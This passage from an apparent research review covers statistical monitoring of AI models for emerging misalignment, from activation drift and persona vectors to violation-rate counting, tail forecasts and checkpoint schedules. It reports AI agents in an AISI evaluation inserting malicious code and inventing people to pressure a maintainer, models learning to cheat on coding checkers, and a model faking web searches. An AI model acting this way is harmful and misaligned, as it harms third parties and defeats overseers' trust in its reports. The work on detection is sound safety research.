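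The full monitor handled this fairly well, missing 6.2 per cent of dangerous checkpoints with a false-alarm rate of 0.9 per cent. This is good evidence that the seven-trait profile reflects more than how much the model was trained. However, GPT-4o wrote the safe answers, while the reckless ones came from an existing dataset, so the two sets may also differ in style or length. Rao and colleagues found emergent misalignment to be highly sensitive to seemingly minor details of the training data. They also saw occasional changes in gradient size during fine-tuning, but these did not reliably coincide with changes in behaviour.

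Harmless drift also builds up over long runs. Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned each model on ordinary instructions for 626 steps. Each model's misalignment rate stayed below 6 per cent throughout, but an alarm based only on distance along the main axis would have falsely flagged about 69 per cent of the checkpoints.

The turning of a safety direction is not specific to danger either. Tsatsos built 38 comparison directions from properties unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Distillation turned these about as much as it turned the direction for harmful requests.

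### Persona vectors as a one-direction alternative

In 2025, Chen and colleagues proposed a simpler monitor based on what they call persona vectors. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a plain-language description of a trait. The researcher prompts the model to show the trait in some answers and suppress it in others, then averages the activations over the tokens of each set. The persona vector is the difference between the two averages. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) uses the same method for 53 traits.

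The main difference from the trait directions above is that Nghiem and colleagues read the activations just before the answer begins, whereas a persona vector comes from the answer as the model writes it.

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes experiments in which adding a persona vector to a model's activations induced misalignment and subtracting it suppressed misalignment. It also describes Chen and colleagues' finding that these vectors predict the personality changes caused by narrow fine-tuning. Together, these results suggest that the persona vector helps cause the misbehaviour. But a cause can act at almost the same time as its effect, so the results don't establish that a change along the vector would appear early enough to give warning.

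Nghiem and colleagues tested a single direction as a monitor by reconstructing the "evil" vector for each of their four models and fitting it to the misalignment rate. It missed only 3.7 per cent of dangerous checkpoints but falsely flagged 25.5 per cent of safe ones. Other fitting methods reduced the false alarms to 8.4 per cent but missed about 15 per cent or more of the dangerous checkpoints. The comparison with the seven-trait readings isn't entirely even, since those used 115 prompts and the persona readings used 20. A developer who tests every flagged checkpoint might still accept the extra false alarms in exchange for a simpler monitor.

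### When the monitor needs recalibration

A new model may use a different scale, and monitors transfer much better to some models than to others. Nghiem and colleagues applied monitors calibrated on the four smaller models to two models with 14 billion weights. On Phi-4, the random forest missed no dangerous checkpoints and falsely flagged 7.4 per cent of the safe ones. On Qwen 2.5 14B, it missed every dangerous checkpoint, even though the calibration set included a smaller Qwen model. A simpler linear model missed 34.5 per cent. Recalibrating the random forest on Qwen 14B's own runs reduced its misses to 16.4 per cent.

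Drift builds up over about 60 steps under LoRA, which trains an add-on to the model, but levels off by step 10 under full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. With a reading every ten steps, the full fine-tuning series shows one jump and then a plateau, so its level no longer indicates how far the run has progressed. Monitors calibrated on LoRA runs still ranked the checkpoints well, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.93, but the random forest missed 21.7 per cent of dangerous ones. A lower threshold would have reduced this to 8.9 per cent, with 2.6 per cent false alarms, but Nghiem and colleagues found that threshold by using the test labels, which a developer would not have.

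For longer runs, they replaced the seven values with the distance along the main axis, the number of steps and the ratio of the two, and added long harmless runs to the calibration data. With an alarm threshold of 50 per cent probability, this version caught every dangerous checkpoint in runs of 626 steps. It falsely flagged none of the ordinary-instruction checkpoints in three models and 2.8 per cent in Gemma. But at a threshold of 60 per cent it missed about 26 per cent of dangerous checkpoints in LLaMA, and at 40 per cent it falsely flagged about 25 per cent of safe ones in Qwen.

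Even the wording of the extraction prompts affects the calibration. Paraphrasing them with GPT-4.1 barely changed AUROC (0.984) but raised the share of dangerous checkpoints missed at the same threshold from 1.8 to 8.8 per cent. Developers should therefore store the exact prompts along with the directions and thresholds.

Recalibrating the monitor did not solve the problem of a model that is misaligned from the start. Drift measures change since the first checkpoint, so it starts at zero for such a model, just as it does for a safe one. The original monitor never raised an alarm on these runs. A recalibrated version flagged every checkpoint when the threshold for counting one as dangerous was 15 per cent or lower. At 22 per cent, where far fewer checkpoints count as dangerous, it still missed 21 per cent of the dangerous checkpoints and falsely flagged 10 per cent of the others. A developer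 therefore needs to test the behaviour of the starting checkpoint directly before using drift to monitor later ones.

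## Rates of rare policy violations

The most direct measurement is how often the model breaks its developer's rules. Counting violations requires no assumptions about what a probe's output or a model's self-description means. However, the violations that matter most are rare, so a measured rate may be based on only a few cases, and a developer can easily mistake chance or grader error for a trend.

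### What to count

A violation rate is the number of units in which a grader finds at least one violation of a written rule, divided by the number of units graded. A unit can be a single answer, a conversation or a run, which is one attempt by an AI agent to complete a task through many actions. The developer also needs a written severity scale and a separate time series for each level. If minor violations fall from 100 to 80 while serious ones rise from 1 to 5, the total falls from 101 to 85 even though the model has become more dangerous.

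The denominator of a violation rate should include only cases in which the violation could have happened. Suppose a model has a search tool in 10,000 of 100,000 conversations and makes a false claim about a web search in 20 of those 10,000. The rate is 20 per 100,000 over all conversations but 200 per 100,000 over those with the tool. If the share of conversations with the tool doubles next month, the overall rate doubles even though the model behaves as before.

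For ordinary chat, one answer per conversation is a reasonable unit for counting violations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI graded only the final answer in each conversation, so the same violation could not be counted several times in a long conversation. Choosing a unit is harder for agents, because one run can contain hundreds of actions and a single bad plan can lead to many violations.

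### Nineteen actions in ten runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported an example in its *Incident Report* in August 2026. AISI ran seven models 122 times on simulated computer networks, where the agents had to solve challenges such as finding protected data. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

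| Model | Runs | Unsanctioned actions | Runs with at least one | Share of runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 17 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 2 | 1 | 3% | 0.5–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |
| All | 122 | 19 | 10 | 8% | 4–14% |

The intervals assume that runs are independent. Assuming that the 19 actions are independent would be much less accurate. When an agent reuses a false identity it has already invented, an evaluator learns little about how often agents invent false identities. AISI describes the actions as clustered into a few connected behaviours, mostly from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. According to a reader's summary of the technical report, in the comments on Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), seven of the 19 occurred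 in one run.

If that summary is right, we can estimate the effect of clustering. When rare events come in clusters, the standard error of the total is roughly the square root of the sum of the squared cluster sizes. If the 19 actions were independent, the standard error would be √19, or 4.4. Suppose instead that one run had seven actions, another had two, and the other ten were spread as evenly as possible over eight runs. The sum of squares is then 49 + 4 + 14 = 67, and the standard error is 8.2. The 19 actions therefore carry about as much information as five independent ones (19²/67).

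Even the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. When agents can affect each other like this, the safest unit of analysis is the whole group of runs that shared an environment. The intervals in the table are probably too narrow.

The 8 per cent figure also applies only to AISI's settings. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task seem impossible without going beyond its intended scope, although some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The figure could be the first point in a time series only if AISI repeated the test with the same models, tasks and permissions.

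### How many conversations a rate needs

Suppose a developer examines n independent conversations and finds no violations. If the true rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting it equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that the result leaves open at 95 per cent confidence:

upper limit ≈ 3/n

After 100,000 clean conversations, the rate could still be 3 per 100,000. In a deployment of a billion conversations, that would mean 30,000 violations.

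Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A sample of 1 million conversations has a 9.5 per cent chance of containing at least one such failure (1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000). A developer would need about 30 million conversations for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one.

Finding a kind of violation that nobody has defined yet takes more data. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated audit would reliably notice a new kind only if it appeared at least 10 times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. With about 700,000 conversations, they could rule out new kinds that occur at a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 or more. For a single kind of violation that the grader already knows how to recognise, the 3/n rule would give a limit of 0.43 per 100,000.

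To detect a change, a developer can compare the counts K₁ and K₂ from two periods of equal size:

z = (K₂ − K₁) / √(K₁ + K₂)

A z above 1.96 is conventionally considered significant at the 5 per cent level. In the table, the rate doubles from 10 to 20 per 100,000.

| Conversations per period | Violations | z |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10, then 20 | 1.8 |
| 300,000 | 30, then 60 | 3.2 |
| 300,000, with violations in clusters of three | 30, then 60 | 1.8 |

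With 100,000 conversations per period, a developer would miss a doubling of the violation rate more than half the time. Tripling the sample raises the chance of detecting it to about 88 per cent. But if violations occur in groups of three, perhaps because the same user keeps repeating a request, the variance triples and cancels the benefit of the larger sample.

Tracking many categories raises the required threshold further. If a developer tracks 20 independent categories and none of them changes, the chance that at least one exceeds a z of 1.96 is 64 per cent. Keeping the overall false-alarm rate at 5 per cent requires a z of about 3.0 for each category. Even with 300,000 conversations, a doubling only just exceeds that threshold.

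### When most flags are mistakes

These calculations assume a perfect grader. Suppose instead that the grader catches every violation but also flags 0.1 per cent of harmless conversations. If the true rate is 0.01 per cent, 100,000 conversations contain 10 violations and produce about 100 false flags, so about 91 per cent of the flags are wrong.

Let s be the share of real violations that the grader flags, f the share of harmless outputs that it flags, and q the overall share of outputs flagged. Then

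q = sp + f(1 − p)

and solving for the true rate gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

In the example, q is about 0.11 per cent, f is 0.1 per cent and s is 1, so the formula returns the true rate of 0.01 per cent. If the result is negative, which can happen by chance, the developer should report a rate of zero with an upper limit.

The correction removes the bias but not the noise. If the true rate doubles, the flags go from 110 to 120, and z is only 0.7 instead of 1.8. The formula is also sensitive to errors in f. If the false-positive rate is 0.11 per cent and the developer believes it is 0.10, the formula gives a violation rate of 0.01 per cent when the true rate is zero. Estimating f with a standard error of 0.001 percentage points would take about 10 million outputs known to be harmless.

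Having people check every flag is usually easier, which in this example means 110 conversations per 100,000. That removes the false positives but doesn't find the violations the grader missed. If the grader always misses half of all violations, the series will be too low but will still double when the true rate doubles. But a change in the share the grader misses would look exactly like a change in the model.

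Williams and colleagues used the same fixed grading prompts before and after release, which makes the forecast and the later measurement comparable. But both rates could be wrong in the same direction, so agreement between them doesn't validate the grader.

### Elicitation probabilities and the Gumbel-tail forecast

Counting violations misses differences in risk between prompts that gave safe answers. A prompt that would produce a violation once in 50 attempts is more worrying than one that would do so once in a billion, even if both gave a safe answer when tested. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this risk with the elicitation probability, which is the probability that a single sampled response to a fixed prompt shows a given behaviour.

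Small elicitation probabilities add up. If 100,000 users each send a prompt with an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one violation is 63 per cent. But much of the risk often comes from a few unusually effective prompts, which a small test set may not contain. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast how effective the worst prompt will be in a much larger set. Their procedure, the Gumbel-tail method, works as follows:

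1. Draw m test prompts from the same source as the deployment prompts and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Turn each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate the share S of all prompts that score at least as high. For the i-th highest score, S is about i/(m + 1).
4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b.
5. For a deployment of n prompts, set S to 1/n and solve for the score: ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a.
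6. Convert the score back into a probability: p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the study of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which log S falls in a straight line as the score rises.

The line means that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose a test of 1,000 prompts gives the top two rows below. From the first row to the second, −log₁₀ p falls from 4 to 3, or to three-quarters of its value, and the forecast continues at that rate.

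| Worst prompt in | −log₁₀ p | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.69 | 2.1% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the risk from the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 per cent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the other 28 per cent of forecasts must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the risk 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the first method.

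The forecasting method did better on a question closer to alignment. Jones and colleagues gave a Claude model up to 100,000 system prompts and multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by an average of 0.05, or 0.14 on questions where no test prompt had pushed that probability above 0.5. Forecasts are most useful in those harder cases, since the model has not yet failed. But a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not predict what it does as an agent with real tools.

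The forecast assumes that the tail stays straight and that the test set contains the kinds of prompt that are most dangerous in deployment. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows how the second assumption can fail. If one prompt in 100 million belongs to a dangerous kind, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while a deployment of 10 billion will contain about 100. The line then describes only the ordinary prompts. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the method underestimated the highest probability that an answer would begin with an offensive word for all eleven models tested. This is a serious weakness in a safety forecast because an underestimate gives false reassurance.

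### Repeating the forecast at each checkpoint

The Gumbel-tail method estimates how a fixed model will behave as it receives more prompts. It does not predict how further training will change the model. In a deployment, the number of prompts can be converted into calendar time. If the method forecasts one highly dangerous prompt in every 30 million and the model receives a million prompts a day, the first should arrive after about a month. Jones and colleagues suggest this use, but the risk in such a forecast rises because prompts accumulate while the model stays the same.

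To build a time series, a developer would have to re-estimate the elicitation probabilities at every training checkpoint, using the same prompts, grader and sampling settings. With 1,000 prompts and 100 answers to each, that is 100,000 answers per checkpoint, or 1.3 million for a run with 13 checkpoints, as in Nghiem and colleagues. The developer could then plot the forecast for a fixed number of prompts, such as the elicitation probability of the worst prompt in a million, against the training step. Extending the plot to future steps would be a second forecast and would need its own evidence.

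Even 100 answers may not be enough, because a prompt with an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 would produce no violations in 100 answers 99 per cent of the time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes importance sampling, which samples answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, then weights each one by how much more or less likely the original model is to give it than the unsafe one. This can estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, where ordinary sampling would usually find no violations. For some behaviours, a developer can avoid sampling by reading the probability of one specific harmful answer directly from the model, but this misses every other way of saying the same thing.

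The research group EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on solutions that cheat on coding problems by exploiting flaws in the program that checks the answers. It then used importance sampling to estimate how often successive checkpoints would cheat on problems whose checking programs had other kinds of flaw. At the earliest checkpoint, the estimate was 3 in a billion, while direct sampling gave about 3 in 10,000. By checkpoint 44, the two were proportionally much closer, with an estimate of 1.2 per cent and a directly sampled rate of 6.6 per cent.

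The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. Over the first three checkpoints, the slope perfectly separated the 6 cases in which cheating later exceeded 10 per cent from the 10 in which it didn't. With only the first two checkpoints, the AUROC was 0.90. But this was an easy test of a precursor, because eight of the ten negative cases came from models that nobody had trained to cheat. The slope mostly had to distinguish one kind of training from another. The published comparison also leaves out the simplest alternative predictor, the directly measured cheating rate, which had already risen from 0.03 to 0.45 per cent by checkpoint 15.

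Importance sampling might still help with behaviour too rare to count. Four kinds of cheating did not appear in direct samples until checkpoint 25, but importance sampling gave estimates above zero for them from the start. Those estimates were very noisy, falling about 800-fold between checkpoints 6 and 15 before rising again. A developer watching the run live could have concluded from that fall that the cheating was becoming less likely.

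### Simulating a deployment before release

Deployment simulation tests a new model on realistic requests before release. Williams and colleagues took conversations from an earlier ChatGPT model, kept everything up to a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next answer. They audited these answers for new kinds of misbehaviour and graded them for known kinds. After release, they graded real conversations in the same way and compared the rates.

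The simulation provides lead time because it runs before the model is released, so it can reveal a problem before anyone receives the harmful answers. It measures how the new model already behaves, so it doesn't need a precursor, but it also can't warn that the model will get worse later.

The study covers about 1.3 million real conversations from four GPT-5-series deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. The 20 categories include hateful content, encouragement of emotional dependence, and lying about tool use. Williams and colleagues fixed their final forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release but before looking at the outcomes. The forecasts for the earlier models are retrospective.

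They first asked whether the simulation predicts if a violation will become more or less common. They compared it with OpenAI's existing tests, which use difficult prompts that had caused misbehaviour before. Among the categories that both methods cover, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of these (92 per cent) and the existing tests for 7 (54 per cent). But a developer can't know in advance which rates will change that much. Over all 27 comparisons, the simulation was right in 20 and the existing tests in 16.

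A forecast of no change from the previous model was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation gave a better estimate than the previous model's rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average error was no lower (p = 0.66). It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. So the simulation seems to detect large changes but add error when little has changed.

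Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of predicted and actual rates across three releases. This mostly reflects large differences between categories, some of which are a hundred times as common as others. For the 20 GPT-5.4 rates they list, the correlation with actual rates works out at about 0.88 for the simulation's predictions and 0.87 for the previous model's rates.

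The simulation's largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had done a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate of 11.0 would have been a much closer prediction.

To find the cause of the forecast errors, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came from differences between the simulated and real environments rather than from changes in what users asked. If the simulation had matched the real environment perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Rates also vary from week to week within one deployment, which limits the accuracy of any single forecast.

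Tools are the hardest part to simulate, because an unreleased model can't safely send real messages or change real files. In a separate experiment on coding agents, the researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses, with access to the original code and past tool results. A model asked to tell simulated runs from real ones mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5 per cent of the time, up from 11.6 per cent when the simulator lacked that access. This is encouraging, but simulated runs can look realistic and still have the wrong rate of violations.

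The counting limits also apply to the simulation, which loses resolution as events become rarer, according to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026). The simulation could also miss an attack like the one AISI saw because old chat conversations rarely put a model in a situation where such an attack is possible.

### Whether minor violations come before serious ones

If minor and serious violations have the same cause, minor ones could give an earlier warning because they are more common. Suppose minor violations occur in 1,000 of every 100,000 conversations and serious ones in 10, and both rates double on the same day. A sample of 1,000 conversations would then give a z-score of 1.8 for the increase in minor violations, while the same score for serious ones would take 100,000 conversations. The developer could therefore detect the change with a hundredth of the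 data by tracking minor violations.

This works only if the two rates move together, and the OpenAI figures give little support for that. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rate rose in 13 of the 20 categories and fell in 7. Lying about tools roughly tripled and hateful content roughly doubled, while needless requests for confirmation fell by more than half and help with violent wrongdoing fell by about a third. A total over all the categories would have hidden most of these changes. But the two releases were trained separately, so rates could still move together within one training run.

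EleutherAI's results suggest that even violations of one kind can have different causes at different times. At checkpoint 15, the model's reasoning contained no words such as "exploit" or "bypass" in 62.5 per cent of successful cheats. By checkpoint 44, that share had fallen to 16.7 per cent. The researchers thought the early cases looked accidental. These may have been ordinary mistakes that happened to pass a faulty check. If so, the count combines two separate phenomena, early mistakes and later deliberate cheating. The more complicated kinds of cheating also tended to appear later, though they weren't necessarily more harmful.

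A researcher could test more directly whether lesser violations come before serious ones by using reinforcement learning, where a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks and may learn to cheat. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* provides a suitable set-up. Its coding tasks contain known loopholes, such as ending the program with a success code before the tests run, and the researchers track how often the model cheats during training. Measuring serious misbehaviour at the same checkpoints would show whether the cheating rate at one checkpoint predicts later serious violations better than the rate of serious violations at that checkpoint does. The test should also include some benign runs in which cheating rises but serious violations do not follow.

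AISI's incident doesn't show whether milder violations come before severe ones in deployed agents. The institute had not anticipated behaviour this severe, but it had no monitoring built to watch the evaluation as it ran, so it could have missed earlier, milder cases. AISI is now auditing past evaluations for comparable behaviour. Milder cases in the records of earlier models would support the idea of a gradual build-up, especially if they became more common from one model to the next on similar tasks.

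## How often to take a reading

A gradual build-up is useful as a warning only if someone takes a reading while it is happening. If a precursor appears 6 steps before a failure and readings come every 10 steps, the chance that any reading falls between the two is 60 per cent. To be sure of an alarm in time, a developer needs

L ≥ kΔ + g

Here L is how many steps before the failure the precursor appears, and Δ is the number of steps between readings. The alarm rule requires k abnormal readings in a row, and training advances by g steps while the developer grades the answers and reacts. With Δ = 10, k = 3 and g = 5, L must be at least 35. Pausing the run during grading reduces g to zero, but in a deployment, users keep sending requests while the grader works.

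More frequent readings don't help if the precursor is too short to act on. Pavithran and Sujith (2021), in *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals*, studied an air duct containing an electrically heated mesh. The air suddenly begins to oscillate violently above a certain heating power. They raised the voltage at a constant rate and measured the pressure 10,000 times a second. The lag-1 autocorrelation rose well before the oscillations began, but the variance didn't rise until almost the moment they began. The faster they raised the voltage, the less warning the autocorrelation gave, and at very fast rates there may be no time to respond. If training behaves similarly, a higher learning rate or more harmful data would shorten the warning, so an interval between readings that suits one run may be too long for the next.

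### Forty steps of fine-tuning

The best evidence on how much the interval between readings matters comes from Schreiber and Goldstein's *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026). They fine-tuned 12 open models, ranging from 4 billion to 671 billion weights, on 5,400 examples of insecure code, and trained a copy of each model on secure code for comparison. They ran most models twice, with different random seeds. At each checkpoint, the models completed 240 sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", three times each. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. They counted a model as misaligned if it scored significantly worse than its copy trained on secure code.

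By that standard, 7 of 23 runs ended in misalignment. For each of these 7, Schreiber and Goldstein found the last safe checkpoint, the latest one that did not differ significantly from the twin. They also measured how much of the run's total gain in writing insecure code the model had made by that checkpoint.

| Model | Run | Last safe step (of 40) | Task learned by then | Final gap in alignment score |
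|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1 | 8 | 93% | 3.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2 | 8 | 100% | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1 | 24 | 97% | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2 | 12 | 75% | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2 | 28 | 87% | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 2 | 32 | 100% | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 2 | 36 | 99% | 2.29 |

On average, the models had learned 93 per cent of the task before misalignment appeared. In 5 of the 7 runs, a developer could have stopped at a safe checkpoint and kept at least 90 per cent of the skill. Schreiber and Goldstein say they saved checkpoints every 5 steps and the safe ones typically fell between steps 8 and 24. However, the safe steps they list are all multiples of four, and three of the seven come after step 24.

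Testing only at the end would have identified all seven misaligned models, but it would have missed earlier versions that were almost as skilled and had no detectable misalignment. One of these existed just 32 steps earlier. A developer who saw only the final result might have discarded the whole run or concluded that the skill and the misalignment were inseparable.

The dates of onset are less certain than they appear in the table, because "no significant difference" can also mean that the test was too noisy to detect one. In its other run, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base ended 1.34 points below its twin and still counted as aligned (p = 0.205), while Qwen3-235B counted as misaligned with a gap of 1.02. The three latest onsets all come from models that counted as misaligned in only one of their two runs. Part of the delay may be the time a small effect took to reach significance.

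The figures also depend on hindsight, because the share of the task learned is measured relative to the final checkpoint, and nobody can identify the last safe checkpoint until a later one fails. In a live run, the developer would need a rule such as stopping when the score on held-out examples levels off.

A checkpoint can also pass the ordinary test after the underlying change has begun. Schreiber and Goldstein gave early-stopped models system prompts designed to bring out misalignment. Under three of these prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43 to 48 per cent of the time, compared with 52 to 53 per cent for the fully trained version and 21 to 27 per cent for the secure-code twin. Testing Qwen with these prompts might therefore have given an earlier warning than the ordinary test. The early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 was much closer to its secure-code twin.

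Fine-tuning on reckless medical advice left much less time to catch misalignment. All 12 models became misaligned. The last safe checkpoint came between steps 1 and 4 in 11 of them, and the other had no safe checkpoint. By then, the models had made on average 38.6 per cent of their total reduction in loss, and none had reached 90 per cent. The code runs measured task score instead of loss, so the 93 and 38.6 per cent figures are not strictly comparable, but the difference in steps is clear. A developer who took the first reading at step 5 would have found every model already misaligned.

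Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that the medical data are closer to the attitudes to harm and safety that the sentences test. The choice of measure matters for the same reason. On a separate test of truthfulness, 7 of the 12 medical models got worse, and for six of them the last safe checkpoint came at an average of 88 per cent of the loss reduction. The right interval therefore depends on both the training data and the measure.

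### Steps, tokens or distance

The choice of time axis can make the same change look sudden or slow. Suppose a misalignment rate climbs between steps 100 and 200 of a 10,000-step run. The climb takes up 1 per cent of a linear axis, where it looks like a jump, but 7.5 per cent of a logarithmic axis that starts at step 1. A climb between steps 5,000 and 10,000 fills half the linear axis but also takes up 7.5 per cent of the logarithmic one. Taking readings at logarithmic intervals therefore suits runs in which most changes come early, but it leaves long gaps between readings near the end.

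Counting tokens instead of steps matters when the batch size changes. If a developer doubles the batch size halfway through training, each later step covers twice as much text, and a change that is steady per token looks twice as fast per step. For a single model, compute is roughly proportional to tokens, so plotting a measurement against either gives much the same picture. Compute is more useful for comparing models of different sizes.

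A developer can also space readings by the model's distance from its starting point, measured in weights, activations or performance. In the medical runs, step 4 was 10 per cent of the way through training by step count, but measured by loss it was 25 per cent of the way for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, 51 per cent for Qwen3-235B and 72 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B. Readings at evenly spaced steps were too far apart early in those runs and closer together than necessary later.

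But a distance axis can also hide a change. In the second DeepSeek-V3.1 run, the model had learned 100 per cent of the task by step 8, and the misalignment developed over the remaining 32 steps. On a plot against the percentage of the task learned, all of the misalignment would appear at the right-hand edge and look instantaneous. A developer who took a reading only each time the model learned another 10 per cent of the task would have stopped testing by step 8, before the misalignment developed.

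For a short fine-tuning run, a sensible schedule is to take readings at steps 1, 2, 4 and 8, then every few steps until the end. Anyone who calls a failure "abrupt" should state the axis and the gap between readings, because a change that happens entirely between two readings will look abrupt on every axis.

### More readings or larger ones

Grading usually limits how many answers a developer can use. Suppose the developer can grade 2,000 answers over 100 steps. Violations normally occur in 2 per cent of answers, and at some unknown step the rate jumps to 10 per cent. The developer sets the alarm threshold to keep the chance of a false alarm over the whole run below 5 per cent.

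| Readings | Answers per reading | Violations needed for an alarm | Chance that one reading after the jump raises it | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 400 | 16 | >99% | 10 |
| 10 | 200 | 11 | 99% | 5.1 |
| 20 | 100 | 8 | 79% | 3.8 |
| 40 | 50 | 6 | 38% | 5.3 |
| 100 | 20 | 5 | 4% | 23 |

With few readings, most of the delay in detecting the jump comes from waiting for the next reading. Taking many smaller readings shortens that wait but makes the jump harder to distinguish from random variation. About 20 readings works best here, but rarer violations would favour fewer, larger readings, because each reading needs enough answers to include some violations.

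The developer can avoid much of the loss in the bottom rows by adding up the violations from several recent readings. Five readings of 20 answers together give as much information as one reading of 100, and the developer can update the total at every step. The only remaining drawback is the fixed effort of loading and running each checkpoint.

Schreiber and Goldstein ran into the same trade-off with GPT-4o. OpenAI's fine-tuning service returned only the final model, so they tried to create checkpoints by training on one portion of the data at a time. Small portions produced no measurable change, and large ones skipped over the transition.

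### Why slowing down needs so many readings

A rate can be estimated from one large reading, but autocorrelation can only be estimated from many readings. With N readings, the standard error of an estimated lag-1 autocorrelation α is roughly √((1 − α²)/N). Suppose α rises from 0.5 to 0.7 between two windows of 20 readings each. The standard errors are 0.19 and 0.16, so the standard error of the change is

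√(0.19² + 0.16²) ≈ 0.25

The change is only 0.2, so it would be indistinguishable from noise. Detecting it with 80 per cent probability at the usual 5 per cent significance level would take about 250 readings in each window.

Taking more readings in the same stretch of training barely helps, because neighbouring readings largely repeat each other. Even with continuous readings, the standard error of the recovery rate |λ| can't fall much below √(2|λ|/T), where T is the length of the window. In this example, the change would still be only about as large as its standard error. The developer needs a longer window than a 40-step fine-tuning run provides.

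Taking few answers per reading makes the problem worse. In the earlier example of a fluctuating violation rate, sampling noise at 400 answers per reading would shrink the measured autocorrelations from 0.5 and 0.7 to about 0.09 and 0.12.

Masuda's variance test avoids autocorrelation and also forecasts the tipping point. If u is the slowly changing condition, the accelerating curve it fits is

variance = a(u_c − u)^(−γ) + b

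The fitted curve shoots upwards at u_c, the forecast tipping point. In simulations, the alarm came before the tipping point in 93 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on the system, and it never went off in 200 runs that had no tipping point. The forecast location of the tipping point was much less reliable. The share of forecasts that missed the true tipping point by at most a tenth of its distance from the start ranged from 21 to 91 per cent. In the main test system, forecasts made at the earliest alarms also tended to place the tipping point too early.

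The method needs little data by the standards of the field, but it still used 100 samples of the system's state at each of up to 50 values of u. If each sample were a violation rate based on 400 answers, the full series would require 2 million answers. An alarm at the tenth value, the earliest possible, would require 400,000. The system must also settle at each value before sampling begins, and a model in the middle of fine-tuning does not settle. Masuda did not apply the method to real data and noted that there is little experimental evidence for the predicted growth in variance. For now, the method is better suited to a planned experiment, in which researchers raise the share of harmful data in stages, than to monitoring an ordinary run.

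### Cheap readings that trigger expensive tests

A developer can partly solve the budget problem by running a quick measurement at every checkpoint and a thorough one only when the quick one looks abnormal. Suppose the thorough measurement takes 20 times as much compute as the quick one. If one quick measurement takes 1 unit of compute, running the thorough one on 100 checkpoints takes 2,000 units. If the quick measurement flags 5 of those checkpoints, the two-stage scheme takes 100 + 5 × 20 = 200 units.

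The weakness is that the thorough test never runs when the simpler reading misses a failure. The developer should therefore also run the thorough test on some unflagged checkpoints, chosen at random. Ten of these extra tests would raise the total to 400 units and give at least a rough idea of how much the simpler reading misses.

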